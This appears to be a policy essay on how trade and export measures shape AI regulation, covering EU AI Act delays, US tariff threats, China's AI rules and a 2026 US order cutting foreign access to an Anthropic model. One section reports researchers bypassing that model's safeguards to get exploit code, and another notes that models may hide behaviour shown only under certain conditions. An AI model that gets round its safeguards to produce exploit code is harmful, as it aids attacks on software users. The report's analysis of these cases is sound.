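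Besides changing dates, the regulation narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that an AI feature meant only for convenience or efficiency doesn't count as one unless its failure would endanger people or property. It moved most of the rules for AI in machinery into the EU's machinery law, to which the Commission must add equivalent requirements by August 2028. It also relaxed the duty on staff training, one of the few areas in which European companies were ahead. Companies must now support their employees' knowledge of AI but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

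Under these changes, the rules for AI in regulated products start last, though they had seemed the most likely to spread. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* and Siegmann and Anderljung both predicted that the Act's effect abroad would be strong for AI in regulated products and weak for systems built for local use.

A manufacturer that has lawfully sold even one unit of a model in the EU before the duties begin can also keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements. A Japanese company that introduces a hospital scanner there in July 2028 could sell it for years under the old rules. This exemption ends if the company significantly changes the design, which might discourage it from making an improvement that would benefit patients. Software for hiring or credit scoring changes more often, so its providers would probably lose the exemption sooner.

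Delay weakens the EU's position as a first mover. Buyers outside Europe have little reason to ask for proof of compliance with duties that nobody has to meet yet. Companies that waited have saved the money that others spent early on advisers and documents, which gives both groups a reason to wait before the next deadline. Other governments have also had time to write their own rules. South Korea's duties for high-impact AI began almost two years before the EU's closest equivalent, so a company that sells in both places may design its procedures for South Korea's rules first.

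Keeping the original date could have done more damage than postponing it. Without standards, each company would have had to guess what level of accuracy was acceptable, and national authorities might have given different answers. Foreign governments would then have had less reason to copy a law that was hard to follow. The postponement could still help the Act spread if the standards bodies use the time to write clear tests.

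In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) doubts that the extra time will solve much, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Anton Leicht, a political scientist whom Schwab and colleagues cite, is more pessimistic about the Act's influence abroad. Leicht argues that such laws spread most easily when few people outside the industry pay attention to them, and that AI is now too prominent for that. The US government, for example, criticised the code of practice as soon as the first companies signed it.

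## How governments have used trade to push or resist AI rules

In 2026, American officials went beyond criticising Europe's digital rules and threatened to tax European goods because of them. China complained at the WTO about a European security law while applying strict AI rules of its own. In June, the United States also barred foreigners from using two of the most capable American models, and everyone else lost access too. Trade agreements are a less confrontational way to influence foreign rules, but few of their AI clauses have much to do with safety.

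### American tariff threats

The US government's main tool is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the president tax imports from countries whose trade practices the government judges unjustifiable, unreasonable or discriminatory. Trump turned to it after the Supreme Court struck down his biggest tariffs (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). On 23 July 2026, the White House used Section 301 to announce tariffs on more than 60 countries, which it accused of doing too little to stop trade in goods made with forced labour.

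The same day, the European Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act after finding that the company favoured its own services in search results and made it hard for app developers to tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. The next day, Trump announced an investigation of the EU, predicted a substantial tariff and said that Europe's penalties on American companies would be "entirely reversed". *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that members of Congress had already asked for an investigation that would also cover the Digital Services Act, a law on online content.

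Retaliation under Section 301 can hit industries other than the one that caused the dispute. Yan Guangpu, a Chinese trade specialist interviewed by 冯 (2026) in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*, expects European exporters with no connection to technology to suffer most. A vineyard that loses American customers because of a rule on search engines has a reason to lobby against that rule. In June Trump threatened a 100% tariff on French champagne and wine because of France's 3% tax on the revenue of large digital companies. Later that month he threatened the same tariff on goods from any EU country planning such a tax, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*.

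Such threats can work. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its own digital services tax, and two days later Canada announced that it would repeal the tax.

There is no comparable case for AI safety. The American demands of 2026 mostly concerned taxes, competition and online content. CNA's *US raises pressure on EU to 'deliver' on non-tariff trade commitments* (2026) reports that in August the United States also pressed the EU to ease laws that make large firms responsible for environmental and social harm in their supply chains. *US proposes new tariffs on 14 partners, including China and the EU* (Stan, 2026) reports that the tariffs the United States proposed in November on 14 economies, including the EU, Japan and South Korea, were a response to excess industrial capacity. Nobody has shown that any of this pressure changed an AI safety duty. The EU postponed the AI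 Act's high-risk duties in July, but the lack of technical standards was sufficient reason to do so.

The threats could still affect how the Commission enforces the Act. The US government would see a fine on OpenAI much as it sees the fine on Google. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, has complained that the EU's fines on Google add up to more than 2% of the EU's budget. If the Commission held back for fear of tariffs, the Act's duties would remain law, but developers would have less reason to comply. Outsiders might never find out that the Commission had held back for this reason, because regulators seldom explain why they didn't impose a fine.

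### China's complaint about "non-technical risks"

On 4 June 2026, China objected in the WTO's Council for Trade in Services to the EU's draft revision of its Cybersecurity Act. *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, says that under the draft the EU could identify "countries of cybersecurity concern" on the basis of "non-technical risks", classify companies from those countries as high-risk suppliers and exclude them. The exclusion would cover 18 critical sectors, including energy, transport and communications, according to China's trade promotion agency, quoted in Global Times' *Chinese businesses warn EU's proposed cybersecurity and industrial bills violate WTO rules* (2026). The exclusion would probably apply to an AI model that a Chinese company supplied to a European electricity grid.

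China called the draft disguised industrial protection and said it would breach the WTO's agreement on services. The trade agency asked the EU to respect "technology neutrality", which in this dispute means judging a product by what it does rather than where its maker is from.

That principle works well for brake hoses, because the manufacturer can't alter a hose once a car assembler has fitted it. But the supplier of a router or an AI model can change it later with an update, and the supplier's government may be able to order the change. Testers also have no reliable way to rule out hidden behaviour that a model shows only under certain conditions. So a "non-technical" risk can still be real. The EU has reasoned this way since at least 2020, when its guidance on 5G networks advised governments to consider whether a foreign state could interfere with a supplier.

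Excluding companies by country does nothing to improve their products. A Chinese company that expects to be shut out whatever it does has no reason to spend money on better security for European customers. Its European competitors would gain those customers without having to make their products safer.

China doesn't always practise technology neutrality either. In 2023 its internet regulator told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from the American chipmaker Micron, citing serious security risks that it didn't describe in detail. China's commerce ministry has promised "resolute countermeasures" if the EU adopts discriminatory restrictions. The EU was still debating the draft at the end of July, so the draft had not yet changed anyone's security practice.

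### What China asks of foreign AI companies

China's compulsory national standard GB 45438 took effect on 1 September 2025. It requires services that generate text, images, sound or video to label the results, both visibly and in metadata that identifies the provider. Foreign companies that offer such services to the public in China must comply too. The EU now also requires machine-readable marks. A developer can probably put both the Chinese and EU marks in one file, so complying with both rules should cost little.

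China's registration system is much more demanding. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In 2024 the national committee for cybersecurity standards published instructions for the assessment. A provider needed a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The instructions are formally guidance, but companies that want to register have good reason to follow them. The assessment resembles the burst test on a brake hose more closely than ISO/IEC 42001 does, because it examines what the model produces and sets a pass mark.

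The 31 risks include discrimination and breaches of privacy, but also content that undermines state power or socialist values. A foreign developer would have to censor its model to pass, so this system is no more likely to spread than China's other rules on online speech. It may still make chatbots in China less likely to discriminate.

The 2024 instructions also required companies that build on someone else's model to use a registered one. This resembles the import ban in Trager and colleagues' plan, because it can keep out a foreign model even when a Chinese company sells the finished product. The requirement benefits Chinese developers. In February 2025 Alibaba's chairman said that Apple would use Alibaba's AI in iPhones sold in China, while in other countries Apple had chosen OpenAI's. But it is hard to say how much business American developers have lost because of the rules, since OpenAI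 and Anthropic don't offer their models in China.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

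Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and gotten it to identify weaknesses in software. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the weakness. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company disabled both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. The company reports that it then tested several weaker models and that all of them, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could write the same code. If so, the order did little to keep that ability from foreign attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same argument in an open letter.

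The government eased the controls in two steps. On 26 June it let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, though Fortune (2026) noted that the government's letter didn't mention Fable 5. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and users worldwide regained access the next day. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' method more than 99% of the time. The filter also stopped more harmless requests from programmers. The company promised to give government testers earlier access to its most advanced models, to report serious misuse faster and to provide computing power for government research. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for judging how serious a method of bypassing safeguards is. The scale has four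 criteria:

- how much the method adds to what an attacker could already do with other tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much skill and effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily other people could find it

Fable 5 returned with the new filter for users in every country. An American order had changed a safeguard worldwide in under three weeks, much faster than the AI Act has changed anything. The immediate safety gain was probably small if other models could write the same code. The promise of earlier testing could do more good, because it covers future models, which may have abilities no existing model has.

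The government didn't publish the order, so its legal basis is uncertain. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* suggests that the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, but those covered particular Chinese customers, never all foreigners.

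Using a model over the internet may not count as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that the answers a model might give don't exist yet, and that the US Commerce Department has said potential access to technology is not a release of it. The government could have added the models to its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 it withdrew the rule that would have created a category for them.

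### From one order to a licensing system

Ten days before the shutdown, Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for showing new models to the government and ruled out compulsory licensing. But on 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and the administration approved a wider release in July. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the delay bad news and said the company had planned an open launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the treatment of Anthropic worked as a threat, because every other developer could see what might happen if it refused. The Center is a progressive think tank and a critic of Trump, but the sequence of events supports its argument.

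Developers can't easily prepare for an unpublished standard. The administration reportedly completed its framework in early August, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that it was still secret in mid-October. Conner also wrote the Center's article.

### Why conditions on exports bind more tightly

A developer that dislikes a country's import conditions can stop selling there, but that won't free it from its own government's export conditions, which apply to every foreign market.

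Suppose a developer makes $200 million a year in profit at home and $50 million in each of six foreign markets. If one foreign government demands a safety test, the developer loses $50 million a year by refusing. If its own government demands the test before any foreigner can use the model, refusing costs $300 million. If the developer also can't tell foreign users from domestic ones, as in June, it loses the whole $500 million. In that case, the home government could impose a requirement up to ten times as expensive as the foreign government could before the developer would prefer to withdraw the model.

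This is another case of Bradford's non-divisibility. Anthropic already maintained two versions of its model, but it couldn't divide its users by nationality, so an order that applied only to foreigners also affected Americans.

Import and export conditions also differ in who loses access. When the EU keeps a product out, those who lose access are mostly Europeans, who can complain to the officials responsible. When the United States stops an export, a German hospital may lose software it depends on even though no German official considered the software dangerous. Germans can't vote in American elections, and the hospital has no obvious way to appeal.

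Foreign customers can respond to export controls by buying elsewhere. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), a technology industry source said customers would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought the US government could switch it off. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) summed up the message to these customers as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI." The industry has a commercial reason to dislike export controls, but the worry is plausible.

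Frequent export bans may lead some customers to choose open models. Developers lose control of these models once they publish them, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The bans could therefore make it harder to protect people if someone later discovers a serious danger.

### AI clauses in trade agreements

Trade agreements that mention AI safety mostly ask governments to cooperate. In the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement of 2020, Chile, New Zealand and Singapore promised only to "endeavour" to promote ethical frameworks for AI. Clauses that companies want, however, are often binding. The 2020 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada forbids governments from making companies hand over source code, or the algorithms in it, as a condition of selling software. A regulator can still ask for code in a specific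 investigation, but a government that wanted to examine the code of every advanced model before release might breach the agreement.

*The Trade Effects of AI Provisions in PTAs*, a study by Sisto and van der Marel for the Brussels trade policy think tank ECIPE, tested whether non-binding clauses can increase trade. From a database of more than 430 trade agreements, they identified 22 types of clause relevant to AI. They found 537 such clauses in 137 agreements, and about 40% were non-binding. The clauses covered customs duties, data protection, the movement of data, intellectual property and newer subjects such as technical standards. Most would have been useful to digital companies even without chatbots.

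Sisto and van der Marel then chose industries that use a lot of AI. Using a 2021 European survey, they ranked industries by the share of firms that used at least one of seven AI technologies and kept those at or above the median. Because few firms used AI at the time, this group includes real estate and the makers of wood and paper products.

They then used a gravity model and trade data from 1995 to 2020 to test whether trade in these industries grew when two countries signed an agreement with more AI clauses. The model controlled for anything that affected all of a country's trade in a given year, for lasting ties between each pair of countries, and for a steady trend in each pair's trade.

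| Version of the test | Binding clauses | Non-binding clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 13.2% more trade | 11.8% more trade |
| Data for every fourth year only | Similar and significant | Similar and significant |
| Adding delayed effects | Not significant | Not significant |
| Adding effects before the agreement | Not significant | Not significant |
| All industries, weighted by AI use | 12.5% to 13.5% | About 8.5% |

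Even the main estimates are significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than the usual 5%. They also describe an agreement with the greatest possible depth of AI clauses. The formula for binding clauses is

change in trade = exp(0.150 × depth − 0.026) − 1

where depth runs from 0 to 1. At a depth of 1 trade rises by 13.2%, but at 0.5 it rises by only about 5%.

The percentages in the last row of the table are hard to compare with the main estimates, so they are weaker confirmation than their high significance suggests. Sisto and van der Marel calculated them by multiplying an effect of about 1% by 12.17, the average number of digital trade agreements per country. The main results lost their significance in the tests with delayed and earlier effects, although Sisto and van der Marel conclude that the results survive both. They found no sign that trade rose before the agreements began,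 which makes it somewhat less likely that growing trade caused the agreements.

The study's comparison of binding and non-binding clauses is more useful for AI policy. Binding clauses seemed to help trade when they covered customs duties or data protection, on which many countries already had similar rules. Non-binding clauses seemed to help when they covered data flows or newer subjects. This fits the idea that governments can usefully cooperate before they are ready to make enforceable promises. But the study measured trade, not safety, and its data ended two years before ChatGPT appeared.

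### Recognising another country's tests

A clause requiring countries to accept one another's AI safety tests would help small developers most, for the reasons given earlier, but no such agreement appears to exist for advanced models. Sisto and van der Marel note that only a few countries have specific rules on matters such as the mutual recognition of AI systems.

Singapore has done something similar for simpler products, through agreements with Finland, Germany and South Korea to recognise one another's security labels for connected household devices such as smart cameras. The AI Act also allows testing bodies in other countries to assess high-risk systems if those countries have an agreement with the EU.

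For advanced models, governments would first need to agree on a test. Foreign testers would also need access to a model before its release, and Conner reports that it is unclear whether the American framework allows developers to share their models with other governments. If it doesn't, British and European officials would have to rely on American results or wait until the model is on sale. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* treats access to these models as a question of sovereignty for other countries, partly because a government needs to test a model before release to make its own decision about the danger in time.

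### Telling safety from protection

None of these measures is known to have lowered an AI safety requirement. The next table sorts them by their effects so far and lists evidence that would help in judging the motive behind each.

| Measure | Result so far | Evidence of a safety motive | Evidence of another motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| American tariff threats | No AI safety duty changed | The US proposes a cheaper rule that protects people as well | The threats stop once American firms are exempt |
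| EU draft on high-risk suppliers | None yet, but would exclude rivals | It covers only systems where sabotage would do serious harm | It covers harmless products that European firms also sell |
| Chinese labelling standard | Raised a requirement | Regulators punish unlabelled Chinese content just as quickly | They mostly pursue foreign services |
| Chinese registration | Raised a requirement and helped to exclude rivals | Any model that passes the tests can register | Foreign models pass but wait much longer |
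| American export controls | Raised one developer's safeguards | Equally capable models face the same limits | Only a company in dispute with the government does |
| AI clauses in trade agreements | No safety requirement changed | Countries accept one another's reliable tests | Clauses mainly stop regulators from inspecting software |

The EU could also show good faith by applying its criteria to friendly countries. If the danger is that a foreign government might interfere with a supplier, the events of June 2026 are a reason to examine American suppliers too. An American order to stop a service could disrupt a European power company as badly as a Chinese order could. The EU could reasonably decide that the American risk is smaller, but it should be able to justify that decision using the same criteria it applies to China.

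The export controls are unusual because they hurt an American company, so ordinary protectionism can't explain them. Critics suspected a grudge against Anthropic, which had tried to limit military uses of its models and which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk earlier in 2026. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* doubts that the model seriously frightened the administration and suggests that the administration was using the law against a company it disliked. The government's request to delay GPT-5.6 is some evidence against this, because OpenAI was on better terms with the administration. But Anthropic found that the earlier GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 could also write the code that caused the alarm, and the government left both on sale.

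The Atlantic Council proposes rules that would make the next case easier to judge. The government would publish the abilities that trigger a review, distinguish a fault the developer can repair from a national emergency, and give companies notice and a way to appeal. It would send Congress written evidence within 48 hours of an emergency order, and the order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. Foreign customers could also compare the criteria with a model's published test results to estimate their risk of losing access to it.
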